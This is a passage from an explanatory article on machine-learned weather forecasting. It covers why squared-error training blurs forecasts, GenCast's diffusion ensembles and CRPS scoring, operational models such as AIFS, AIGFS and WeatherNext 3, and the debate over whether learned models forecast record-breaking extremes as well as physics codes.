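The middle term vanishes because $Y$ equals $\mu$ on average. The forecast $c$ does not affect the variance of $Y$, so only moving $c$ closer to $\mu$ reduces the error. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to output the average of the possible outcomes separately at each grid point.

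The average of several possible weather patterns may not be a possible pattern itself. If a band of rain will drop 20 mm on either town A or town B, with equal chances, and leave the other dry, the average is 10 mm on each town, which is not one of the possible outcomes.

| Forecast for A and B (mm) | Squared error if A gets the rain | Squared error if B gets the rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
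| 20 and 0 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 0 and 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 and 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A forecast of drizzle in both towns gets the best score, although everyone knows it won't happen. The table also shows what meteorologists call the *double penalty*. A forecast that puts the rain in the wrong town is penalized once for missing the rain that fell and again for predicting rain that didn't, so it scores worse than a forecast of no rain.

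The blurring gets worse with lead time. A day ahead, the possible positions of a storm are close together, and their average still looks like a storm. Ten days ahead, they may be scattered across a continent, and the average is a faint smudge. Averaging can also make winds too weak. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, although the speed would be 10 metres per second either way. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that wind speeds computed from GraphCast's output were much too low on average.

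Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, estimated GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its features have realistic strength, at 1,250 km, about 45 times its grid spacing at the equator. They then trained GraphCast a little further with a modified loss that penalizes misplaced features separately from features that are too weak or too strong at each scale. The network could therefore no longer lower its loss by weakening features it couldn't place. This improved the effective resolution to 160 km and also improved forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. Much of the blur therefore came from the choice of loss, not from a limit on what this kind of network can represent.

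### GraphCast against HRES

DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979–2017 and tested it on 2018. A *target* was a combination of a quantity, a height and a lead time, such as the temperature at 850 hPa five days ahead. The test had 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 lead times each. DeepMind scored each target by its RMSE over the globe and the year.

GraphCast starts from ERA5, while HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs slightly. If both were scored against ERA5, HRES would have an error at the start of each forecast. DeepMind therefore scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the series of states from which HRES forecasts start. This removes that initial error, but it means the two models were scored against slightly different data. ERA5 comes from a coarser grid, so it probably contains less fine detail for a forecast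 to get wrong.

DeepMind started GraphCast's forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC to limit how much they benefited from later observations. ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour windows, so its estimate for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later. A forecast that starts from that estimate already includes information from the period it is meant to predict. At 06:00 and 18:00, ERA5 uses observations from only up to three hours later, close to what the operational analysis does.

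GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of the targets, and on 89.9% the difference was statistically significant. An abstract on DeepMind's website, *GraphCast* (2023), reports 89.3% for a different set of 2,760 targets. HRES did best in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training loss gives errors the least weight. In the troposphere, where nearly all weather occurs, GraphCast had the lower error on 99.7% of targets.

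These shares don't show how large the gains were. GraphCast's error was 7–14% lower than that of HRES for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. This surface is about 5.5 km up, and its height traces the large highs and lows that steer the weather. When errors double every two days, a 7% cut adds about five hours of lead time and a 14% cut about ten. Errors grow more slowly later in a forecast, so the same percentage cut adds more hours there. Physics forecasts have gained about a day of lead time per decade, so five to ten hours corresponds to two to four years of progress.

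GraphCast still had a lower RMSE than HRES on 88.0% of the targets after DeepMind smoothed both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest error. DeepMind did this to check whether GraphCast had won only by blurring its forecasts, which lowers RMSE and which HRES isn't designed to do. GraphCast was therefore better at predicting the average outcome. But RMSE is a poor guide to which model is better for someone who needs to know how hard the wind will gust in a particular storm, because the average outcome is of little use to them.

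DeepMind's researchers ran this test on their own model, but others can now run similar ones. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark from Google and ECMWF, provides training data, reference data and open code for scoring both physics codes and learned models. Its measures follow the practice of the leading weather centres.

### Drawing the next state from noise

Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast by running it many times from slightly different starting states, but it beat ENS on only 27% of targets. Each member's forecast was already blurred towards the average, so the members differed too little and the ensemble was overconfident.

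GenCast draws a sample from the possible outcomes instead of averaging them. It is a *diffusion model*, the type of network behind many image generators. To train it, DeepMind took a real change in the weather from ERA5, added random noise, and had the network estimate the clean version from the noisy one and the two preceding weather states, 12 hours apart. The noise ranged from barely noticeable to strong enough to hide the change completely.

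A forecast runs this in reverse. It starts with pure noise in place of the next state. The network estimates the clean version, the program moves the noisy candidate part of the way towards that estimate, and the process repeats at a lower noise level. After 20 levels, the candidate is a sharp map of how the weather changes over 12 hours, and adding it to the current state gives the next one:

$$X^{t+1} = X^{t} + S\,Z$$

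$Z$ is the finished candidate and $S$ converts it from standardised units back to degrees, metres per second and so on.

The network is again trained on squared error, so each estimate is again an average. The final result isn't blurred because each estimate averages only over outcomes compatible with the current candidate, and fewer outcomes remain compatible as the noise fades. In the two-town example, suppose the noise has a typical size of 100 mm and the candidate happens to be 100 mm wetter at A than at B. That is very weak evidence for A. It raises the probability of rain there to 55%, so the best estimate is 11 mm at A and 9 mm at B. Moving towards this estimate tilts the candidate slightly further towards A. By the time the noise is down to 20 mm, the candidate is about 24 mm wetter at A, the probability of rain there is 77%, and the estimate is 15.4 mm at A and 4.6 mm at B. At a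 noise of 5 mm, the estimate is 20 mm at A and none at B. If the initial noise had favoured B, the rain would have ended up there. Over many runs, each town gets the rain about half the time, which is the right forecast.

GenCast repeats the procedure 30 times to reach 15 days, with fresh noise at every step. Running it again from the same starting point gives a different but equally plausible forecast, and 50 runs make an ensemble. Unlike the members of ENS, all 50 members in the final version of GenCast start from identical states, so they differ only because of the noise.

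GenCast has the same encoder and decoder as GraphCast and a similar mesh, but it replaces message passing with a *transformer*, in which each node draws directly on every node within 32 connections of it and the network computes how much weight to give each one. Its states have 13 pressure levels instead of 37. DeepMind chose a 12-hour step because ERA5 assimilates observations in 12-hour windows. A shorter step would sometimes stay within one window and sometimes cross into the next, and the weather in ERA5 changes more erratically between windows than within them.

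Price and colleagues illustrate the difference in sharpness with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts of humidity were as detailed as ERA5 both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of its 50 forecasts was blurry and looked much like GraphCast's single forecast.

### Scoring an ensemble

RMSE can't reward an ensemble for expressing the right amount of uncertainty, so the comparison with ENS used the CRPS. For an ensemble with members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an outcome $y$, the integral that defines the CRPS reduces to two averages:

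$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{m'}|x_m - x_{m'}|$$

The first is the typical distance between a member and the outcome. The second is half the typical distance between two members, and subtracting it gives credit for spread.

Suppose three members predict 2, 4 and 6 °C and the temperature turns out to be 5 °C. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The distances between members, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 16, and dividing by $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ gives 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C. If all three members had predicted 4 °C, they would get no credit for spread and score 1 °C, which is worse. Members at −4, 4 and 12 °C would score 2.11 °C, because the credit for spread doesn't make up for their larger average distance from the outcome. Over many forecasts, an ensemble scores best when its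 spread matches the real uncertainty.

### GenCast against ENS

The design followed that of the GraphCast test closely.

| | GraphCast and HRES | GenCast and ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 1979–2017 | 1979–2018 |
| Test year | 2018 | 2019 |
| Forecast | 10 days in 6-hour steps | 15 days in 12-hour steps |
| Score | RMSE | CRPS, 50 members each |
| Reference for the learned model | ERA5 | ERA5 |
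| Reference for the physics code | Starting states of HRES | Starting states of HRES |
| Targets | 1,380 | 1,320 |
| Learned model more accurate on | 90.3% | 97.2% |

The final figure is 97.2%, which Price and Willson (2024) also give in *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions*. The preprint by Price and colleagues had 97.4%. Beyond a lead time of 36 hours, GenCast scored better on more than 99% of targets. The 1,320 targets are far from independent, because a model that predicts temperature well at five days will usually do so at five and a half. DeepMind left rainfall out of the targets because it didn't trust ERA5's rainfall data enough to use it as a reference.

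GenCast's largest gains came in the first three to five days, for surface quantities and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere, where its CRPS was often 10–30% lower than that of ENS. These percentages don't convert readily into hours of lead time, because errors near the ground don't grow at a steady rate over the first few days. For tropical cyclones one to four days ahead, DeepMind found that the average track of GenCast's ensemble was as accurate as that of an ENS forecast made 12 hours closer to the event. Physics forecasts in general have historically taken about five years to improve by half a day.

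DeepMind also estimated what the better forecasts would be worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for a cyclone. If preparing costs 1% of the loss from being caught unprepared, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance of a hit is above 1%. Relative economic value scores a forecast used in this way from 0, for knowing only how common cyclones are, to 1, for perfect foresight. In the preprint, GenCast's value was 11% higher than that of ENS one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. GenCast also did better on heat, cold and wind so extreme that they occur about once in seven years at a given place, though some of the differences at long lead times were not statistically significant. Whether learned models can also handle events beyond anything in their training data is disputed.

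All of these scores are computed for one place at a time, so an ensemble could do well on them while getting the spatial pattern wrong. A power grid operator, for instance, needs to know whether the wind will drop at many wind farms at once. DeepMind therefore recomputed the CRPS for averages and maxima over circular regions of 120 to 3,828 km, and GenCast beat ENS on about 98% of those targets too. In a simplified test using the locations of 5,344 wind farms, GenCast's forecasts of regional wind power were about 20% better than ENS's up to two days ahead and remained significantly better up to a week ahead.

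The test favoured GenCast at very short lead times. Forecasts were scored against a single best estimate of the atmosphere, and every GenCast member started from that estimate, whereas ENS members started from varied states to represent the uncertainty, which hurt their early scores. This can't explain much of the result, because the preprint's version of GenCast did vary its starting states and won about as often, and GenCast's lead in the number of targets was greatest after the first day and a half. ENS also had an advantage, since its starting analyses included observations from up to two hours further past the start time than GenCast's did.

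DeepMind compared the output of both systems without post-processing and did not determine how much a correction like EMOS would change the gap. In 2019, ENS also still ran on its older, coarser grid.

Diffusion explains only part of GenCast's advance over GraphCast. DeepMind trained a network with GenCast's architecture to minimize squared error on a single 12-hour forecast, then ran it from 50 altered starting states. That ensemble matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets, compared with 27% for the ensemble made with GraphCast. GraphCast probably did worse partly because training on forecasts of up to three days had blurred its output more. Diffusion still made a clear difference, since GenCast beat the simpler ensemble on 99% of targets and the simpler ensemble was consistently overconfident.

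### What the forecasts cost to compute

According to *GraphCast*, a ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one TPU, a Google chip designed for neural networks, while HRES takes about an hour on 11,664 processor cores. GenCast needs 39 evaluations of its network for each 12-hour step, or 1,170 for a 15-day forecast, and takes about eight minutes on a newer TPU. All 50 forecasts in an ensemble can run at the same time on 50 chips. Price and Willson write that ENS takes hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors.

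Training takes far more computing than a forecast. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or about 21,500 chip-hours. The same chips could have made 1.3 million forecasts in that time, enough for two a day for more than 1,700 years. GenCast trained for about five days on 32 newer TPUs. Each of its forecasts takes longer and an ensemble needs 50 of them, so running two ensembles a day for less than ten months would use as much computing as the training did.

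Comparing one TPU with thousands of processor cores exaggerates the saving in computation, because a TPU does far more arithmetic per second than a core. HRES also produces a more detailed forecast in its hour, with a finer grid and more vertical levels. The training figures cover only each model's final run, not the experiments that led to its design.

Neither figure includes the resources needed to produce the data. As Price and Willson acknowledge, traditional models supply both the training data and the starting conditions for models such as GenCast, so a weather service that uses GenCast still needs a new analysis for every forecast.

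## Learned weather models in daily use since 2025

Since 2025, ECMWF and the US weather agency NOAA have run learned models daily alongside their physics codes. Google also runs its own, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use Google's cyclone forecasts. DeepMind tested GraphCast and GenCast on past weather, whereas a model in daily use has to start from whatever observations have arrived and finish on time, and nobody can tune it on the weather it will forecast.

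### AIFS and AIGFS

ECMWF's learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS Single, which makes a single forecast, went into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for the tracks of tropical cyclones. AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July, and ECMWF again reported gains of up to 20%, citing surface temperature. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes the ensemble's method, reports improvements of 5–20% over the physics ensemble for variables such as temperature near the ground and at 850 hPa. The learned ensemble's rainfall forecasts were better than the physics ensemble's for about the first eight days but worse towards the end of the 15-day forecast, probably because its members differed too little.

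ECMWF has also put a little physics back into AIFS Single by adding *bounding layers*, which keep some outputs within physical limits. For example, they prevent negative rainfall predictions. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these constraints substantially improved rainfall forecasts.

AIFS ENS runs more than ten times faster than the physics ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy. This is partly because its grid is coarser, at 31 km against 9 km. Halving the grid spacing of a physics code takes about eight times as much computation, so running the IFS at 31 km would by itself cut the computation about fortyfold.

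NOAA's learned model, AIGFS, has been operational since December 2025. Wang, Cui and colleagues explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025) that NOAA made AIGFS by training GraphCast further on a mixture of ERA5, HRES data and analyses from its physics code, the Global Forecast System (GFS). A 16-day forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs. It takes about 40 minutes, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

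The grids differ here too, at about 28 km for AIGFS and 13 km for the GFS. NOAA's learned ensemble, AIGEFS, has the same grid spacing as its physics counterpart and needs 9% of the computing, an 11-fold saving compared with 330-fold for AIGFS. TechSpot reports that NOAA's figures also exclude the energy used in training.

Wang and colleagues found that AIGFS was generally more accurate than the GFS and markedly better at predicting cyclone tracks five to six days ahead, but somewhat worse at predicting their strength. AIGEFS performed about as well as the physics ensemble.

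### The 2025 hurricane season

Tropical cyclone forecasts can be tested without using a physics code's analysis as the reference. After each season, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) reconstructs every storm's path and maximum wind and scores the forecasts against these reconstructions. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in its operations. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic, with distances converted to kilometres.

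| Forecast | Track, 1 day (km) | Track, 3 days (km) | Track, 5 days (km) | Wind, 1 day (knots) | Wind, 3 days (knots) | Wind, 5 days (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, ensemble average | 49 | 123 | 321 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF physics code (IFS) | 70 | 190 | 323 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| NOAA physics code (GFS) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| NOAA regional hurricane code (HFAI) | 84 | 198 | 334 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
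| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Statistical baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The baseline uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms, so a model that can't beat it has no skill. Human forecasters consult all the models to produce the official forecast. Google's model had a smaller track error than the official forecast up to three days ahead.

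Three days ahead, Google's track error was 35% lower than the IFS's. At five days the two were level in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific Google's error was 162 km, compared with 252 km for the IFS. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, so one hurricane that was unusually hard to forecast could change them considerably. More recently, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that Google's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific for the season up to 6 September 2026.

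Physics codes are more competitive at forecasting hurricane strength. NOAA's two regional hurricane codes were nearly as accurate as Google's model in the Atlantic, and they beat it in the eastern Pacific in forecasts 60 hours or more ahead. In five-day forecasts for the eastern Pacific, the better NOAA code had an error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 knots for Google's model.

By contrast, the IFS and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, were hardly better than the statistical baseline at predicting maximum winds. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS had better tracks than the IFS in 2025 but almost no skill for intensity. A likely reason is that a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, which a 31 km grid smears out, so a network trained only on gridded analyses learns storms that are too weak. Google also trained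 its model on records of actual cyclones, which give more accurate maximum winds than the gridded analyses.

### How WeatherNext 3 makes a forecast

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. The model makes 64 forecasts of the next 15 days and starts a new set every hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026).

WeatherNext 3 takes as input two estimates of the atmosphere's state six hours apart and the 12 latest hourly images, six for each state, from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The images have 11 channels, covering visible and infrared light, and show where the clouds and water vapour are. They arrive within about an hour, while ECMWF's analysis takes much longer. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the latest available analysis is for 06:00. WeatherNext 3 uses the physics code's two-hour forecast from that analysis as its state for 08:00,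 along with the satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. The earlier state is for 02:00, with the images from 02:00 to 07:00.

As in GraphCast, encoders move these data to a mesh of triangles around the globe. One encoder handles data on a 0.25° grid and another handles data on a 0.1° grid, whose points are about 11 km apart at the equator. A 32-layer transformer then processes the data on the mesh, and decoders return the results to the two grids. Each step covers six hours, but the network fills in surface quantities, including cloud cover and sunshine, for every hour at 0.1°. It also predicts the next satellite images, which become inputs for the following step.

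Another output, the *station head*, predicts temperature and humidity at individual places. It combines the network's internal numbers around a location with the location's exact elevation, whether it is on land or at sea, and the time. Google trained it on measurements from ships, buoys, about 5,000 airport stations and about 15,000 stations in regional networks. Once trained, it can make a prediction for a hillside with no weather station.

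### Training an ensemble with noise

WeatherNext 3 makes an ensemble the same way as WeatherNext 2, Google's previous model. It feeds a short list of random numbers into the network's layers and produces the forecast for each time step in a single evaluation, with different lists giving different forecasts. GenCast instead refines a map of noise over many evaluations of its network.

Training has to ensure that the differences mean something. Google therefore trains the network on the CRPS, the score used to compare GenCast with ENS, instead of on squared error. In the simplest case the network makes two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same starting state with different random numbers. If the outcome is $y$, the loss at one place is

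$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

The last term has a larger weight than in the formula for scoring a finished ensemble, to allow for there being only two members.

In the earlier example, a band of rain will drop 20 mm on one of two towns. A network that always predicts 10 mm for each town is off by 10 mm every time and gets no credit for spread, so its loss is 10. If the random numbers instead determine which town gets the full 20 mm, each forecast is right half the time and off by 20 mm the other half, so the average error is still 10 mm. But two such forecasts also differ by 20 mm half the time, and the credit is half their average difference, which brings the loss down to 5. The network therefore gets a lower loss by putting all the rain on one town and varying which one, instead of predicting drizzle in both as squared error encouraged.

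The loss scores each town separately, so it would be just as low for a network that forecast heavy rain in both towns half the time and in neither town the rest of the time. In practice, Rasp and colleagues find that the method produces largely realistic weather patterns. This is probably because the same few random numbers affect the whole globe, which makes it hard for the network to vary the weather in each place independently.

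WeatherNext 3 also switches off random parts of the network while it forecasts, so each ensemble member comes from a slightly different network. This represents uncertainty in the model itself, much as ECMWF's random changes to its parametrisations do. Google trained two separate networks for the same reason.

### How much WeatherNext 3 gained over physics

Rasp and colleagues took a version trained on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on all of 2024. At airport stations that Google had left out of training, the station head's temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than ENS's at short lead times. Gains for humidity were similar. For wind, which the station head doesn't predict, the reduction was about 5%.

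The comparison used ENS with no post-processing except an adjustment for the height difference between the grid and the station. The network's station head makes many of the corrections that post-processing would, so applying a statistical correction to ENS might have narrowed the 40% gap. However, such corrections usually need past measurements from the station, and the network had none for these stations.

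WeatherNext 3's rainfall results depend heavily on the reference data. At short lead times, its CRPS was up to 60% lower than that of the earlier global models when measured against IMERG, a satellite-based estimate, up to 30% lower against US radar and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. The model trained on IMERG, so the radar and gauges are fairer tests. Starting a forecast every hour instead of every six hours added another two to three hours of lead time for rain.

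WeatherNext 3's forecasts of the atmosphere above the surface were roughly 5% better than WeatherNext 2's, a gain of about six hours of lead time. This came a little more than a year after WeatherNext 2, while physics codes historically took two and a half years to improve that much. In a live test from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat the second version of AIFS ENS by about 10% in the first week of the forecast.

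Google ran all of these tests on its own model. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* provides an outside check by scoring AI and physics models daily and publishing the rankings and its tools.

### Tests that physics codes won

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's two operational ensembles, the learned AIFS ENS and the physics-based IFS ensemble, on wind speed ten metres above the ground at 9,246 weather stations. They used forecasts from July to November 2025 and scored those from 13 September onwards. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of the IFS ensemble at every lead time from 1 to 15 days.

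Before correction, both ensembles scored worse than a forecast that repeated the range of the last 50 winds measured at each station. Correcting them with EMOS, which adjusts an ensemble's average and spread, greatly improved both and removed most of the gap between them. The IFS kept a significant lead for the first four days. From day 5 to day 12 AIFS was slightly ahead, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from using a forecast for a whole grid cell to predict the wind at a single gauge. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the finer grid of the IFS may explain part of the gap. They also note that in ECMWF's own tests on an earlier period, AIFS forecast the same quantity better in the tropics and most of the Northern Hemisphere.

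Learned models have a different weakness with atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the US West Coast's rain. Davis, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models*, compared HRES with five learned models, including GraphCast, on 152 days of forecasts from the winter of 2023–24. The learned models often had lower RMSE for individual variables, but HRES was better at predicting whether a river would be present in the first four days of the forecast. Microsoft's Aurora had some of the best RMSE scores but was the worst at predicting rivers. Swenson, Moore and Mahoney (2026), in *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models*, found that the rivers in GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were slightly too weak and too small, as one would expect from models whose training rewards blurring. Neither paper tested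 newer ensembles such as WeatherNext 3, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

Learned models can also underestimate a storm's winds. In a two-day forecast of Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland in January 2025, AIFS Single placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based IFS. But according to ECMWF slides, AIFS Single forecast a top wind speed of 33 metres per second, compared with 46 from the IFS. The force of wind on a building grows with the square of its speed, so wind at 33 metres per second exerts about half as much force as wind at 46.

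The evidence on flash floods is weaker. *Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction* (2026) compared GraphCast, AIFS and the Chinese model FuXi with WRF, a regional physics code, over periods around three floods in and near Luxembourg. AIFS was best at predicting whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall in six hours, with a critical success index of 0.37, compared with 0.34 for WRF. This index is the number of correct rain forecasts divided by the number of times rain was forecast or fell. GraphCast and AIFS also had temperature errors about 10% lower than WRF's. But only WRF reproduced the pattern of heavy rain in the catastrophic flood of July 2021.

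A 1 mm threshold has little to do with floods, so the rain pattern is the more relevant result, but it comes from comparing maps of one event by eye. A referee also pointed out that WRF had received local observations that the learned models hadn't, while AIFS had trained on data from the years of the floods. The 12 km grid was too coarse to simulate thunderstorms directly, so direct simulation of storms can't explain WRF's success.

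### What learned models take from physics codes

AIFS starts from the same analyses as the IFS. ECMWF makes these analyses with its physics code and around 60 million observations. AIGFS was trained partly on the GFS's analyses, and AIGEFS starts from the same set of altered states as NOAA's physics ensemble.

Even WeatherNext 3, which uses satellite images and weather station data, needs a starting state from ECMWF. It learned mainly from ERA5 for the years up to 2015, and from HRES starting states and short forecasts for later years. Its station head also relies on data from physics-based models. At first, the head was badly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, so Google added 2,000 imaginary stations for every hour of training data and filled in their readings from ERA5 and HRES.

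A change to the physics code therefore affects the learned models. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS on 12 May 2026, it released a new version of AIFS ENS on the same day. Google trained the production version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June, including experimental output that the new IFS had produced since January, to adapt the network to the new starting states.

### Forecasting from observations alone

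ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) project is testing whether a learned model can forecast without reanalysis or analysis data. It trains a version of AIFS only on observations and starts each forecast from observations. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows* (2026) calls the approach "truly 'model-free'" because neither training nor forecasting involves a physical model.

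ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains how the AI-DOP prototype works. The network reads the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks and builds an internal representation of the atmosphere. It then steps that representation forward in time and predicts what the instruments will measure. The 30 hours matter because satellites and balloons sample only part of the atmosphere in any one block. In conventional data assimilation, the background forecast carries forward information from earlier observations, whereas AI-DOP has to get that information from the observations themselves.

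The first results showed that the idea works. *GraphDOP* (2024), which describes an early version, reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. Its forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground were competitive with those of the IFS, and in the tropics its five-day forecasts were closer to the observations than the IFS's. But in a June 2025 presentation, ECMWF acknowledged "many deficiencies" compared with both the IFS and AIFS, although some surface scores were comparable.

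A network can learn a good deal about how the atmosphere moves without a physics code to fill the gaps in its data, but in those tests AI-DOP forecast less well overall than a network that had one. AI-DOP used only some of the available observations, so part of its shortfall may come from missing data. ECMWF now runs the prototype every day in real time on grids of about 100 km and 30 km, and it can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving.

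Even if direct observation prediction scored better, a weather service would also have to consider its reliability before depending on it. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that the method would be vulnerable to interruptions in the supply of observations and to changes in instruments or their calibration. The paper predicts that weather services will probably be cautious and use it alongside other methods at first.

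### The physics codes that agencies still run

ECMWF still runs the IFS to produce analyses and physics-based ensemble forecasts. When it launched AIFS ENS, ECMWF described the physics ensemble as "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with other parts of the Earth system, such as the ocean. NOAA still runs the GFS and its physics ensemble, which supply starting states for its learned models and predict cyclone strength better than those models do. It also combines the physics and learned ensembles, and Wang and colleagues found the combination more accurate than either alone. The NHC still uses regional hurricane codes, which remained among the best predictors of storm strength in 2025.

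*AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes two parallel streams of work at ECMWF. One keeps physics-based data assimilation and runs both the IFS and AIFS from its analyses. The other aims for a purely learned system that goes from observations to forecasts.

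## The dispute over record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A physics code uses the same equations whether or not the temperature breaks a record. A learned model is trained on only a few decades of past weather, so one might expect it to do worse than a physics code on a day hotter than any in its training data, even if it does better on ordinary days. But modellers also used past weather to tune some of the constants in physics codes.

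Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared physics-based and AI forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and found that the physics-based forecasts were better. Several replies followed between June and October 2026, and Zhang is an author of one. The replies dispute what the result means more than the numbers.

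### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979–2017, the period on which most of the models had trained. For each calendar month and each land grid point outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind. Any value beyond these limits in the test years counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce thousands of heat records, since every grid point counts separately, twice a day. Heat records still made up only about one in 1,100 cases, so they barely affect scores averaged over all days.

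Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and those two models and Pangu-Weather all forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES had a lower RMSE than all three models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond day five. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. HRES showed much less of this pattern, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They think HRES did better because physical laws have no such cap.

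However, a local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on data from the whole globe. A July temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may have learned to do so from similar storms in other regions.

### Averages and random draws on record days

Suppose the record temperature is 38 °C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of being 40 °C and an 80% chance of being 30 °C. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average, 32 °C, so it will never forecast a record in this situation, even though the forecast is based on the correct probabilities.

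The table compares this forecast with two others over many such days. One is drawn at random from the same probabilities, without knowledge of the outcome, and the other is always 40 °C.

| Forecast | Mean squared error on record days | Mean squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|
| The average, 32 °C | 64 | 16 |
| A random draw, 40 °C one time in five and otherwise 30 °C | 80 | 32 |
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 80 |

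Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards forecasters for predicting extremes, however unlikely they are. A forecast of 40 °C every day would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on record days. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of the learned models' apparent weakness comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. GraphCast estimates an average, while HRES is a single run of a physics code and so represents one possible outcome. Averaging does explain why learned models miss records. But it doesn't explain why HRES had a lower error on record days, because the random draw is also one possible outcome, and in the table it does worse than the average even there. This holds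 in general. If $y$ is the actual temperature and $X$ is an independent draw from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$E\big[(X-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Whatever the outcome, the draw's expected squared error is higher than that of the average by $\sigma^2$ (16 in the example). The average therefore still has the lower expected squared error when days are selected by their outcome.

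The same reasoning applies to the errors that grew with the margin. Suppose a perfect forecast of the average explains 90% of the variance in temperature, and that temperatures and forecast errors follow bell curves. On days 10 °C above normal, the forecast is 9 °C above normal on average, and on days 20 °C above normal, it is 18 °C above. The shortfall doubles from 1 °C to 2 °C even though nothing caps the forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this point against Zhang and colleagues' reading in *Beyond the record*. However, random draws would fall short by the same amounts on average, and HRES fell short by much less than the learned models.

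HRES must therefore differ from a random draw. It may carry extra information, so that it tends to forecast 40 °C on the days that reach 40 °C. It may also forecast extremes such as 40 °C too often. The learned models, for their part, may forecast less than the true average, perhaps because they fail to extrapolate, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, or because of their training loss. Pangu-Weather trained on absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median. In the example, the median is 30 °C, and forecasting it gives a squared error of 100 on record days, which is worse than that of the random draw.

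### What sets HRES apart

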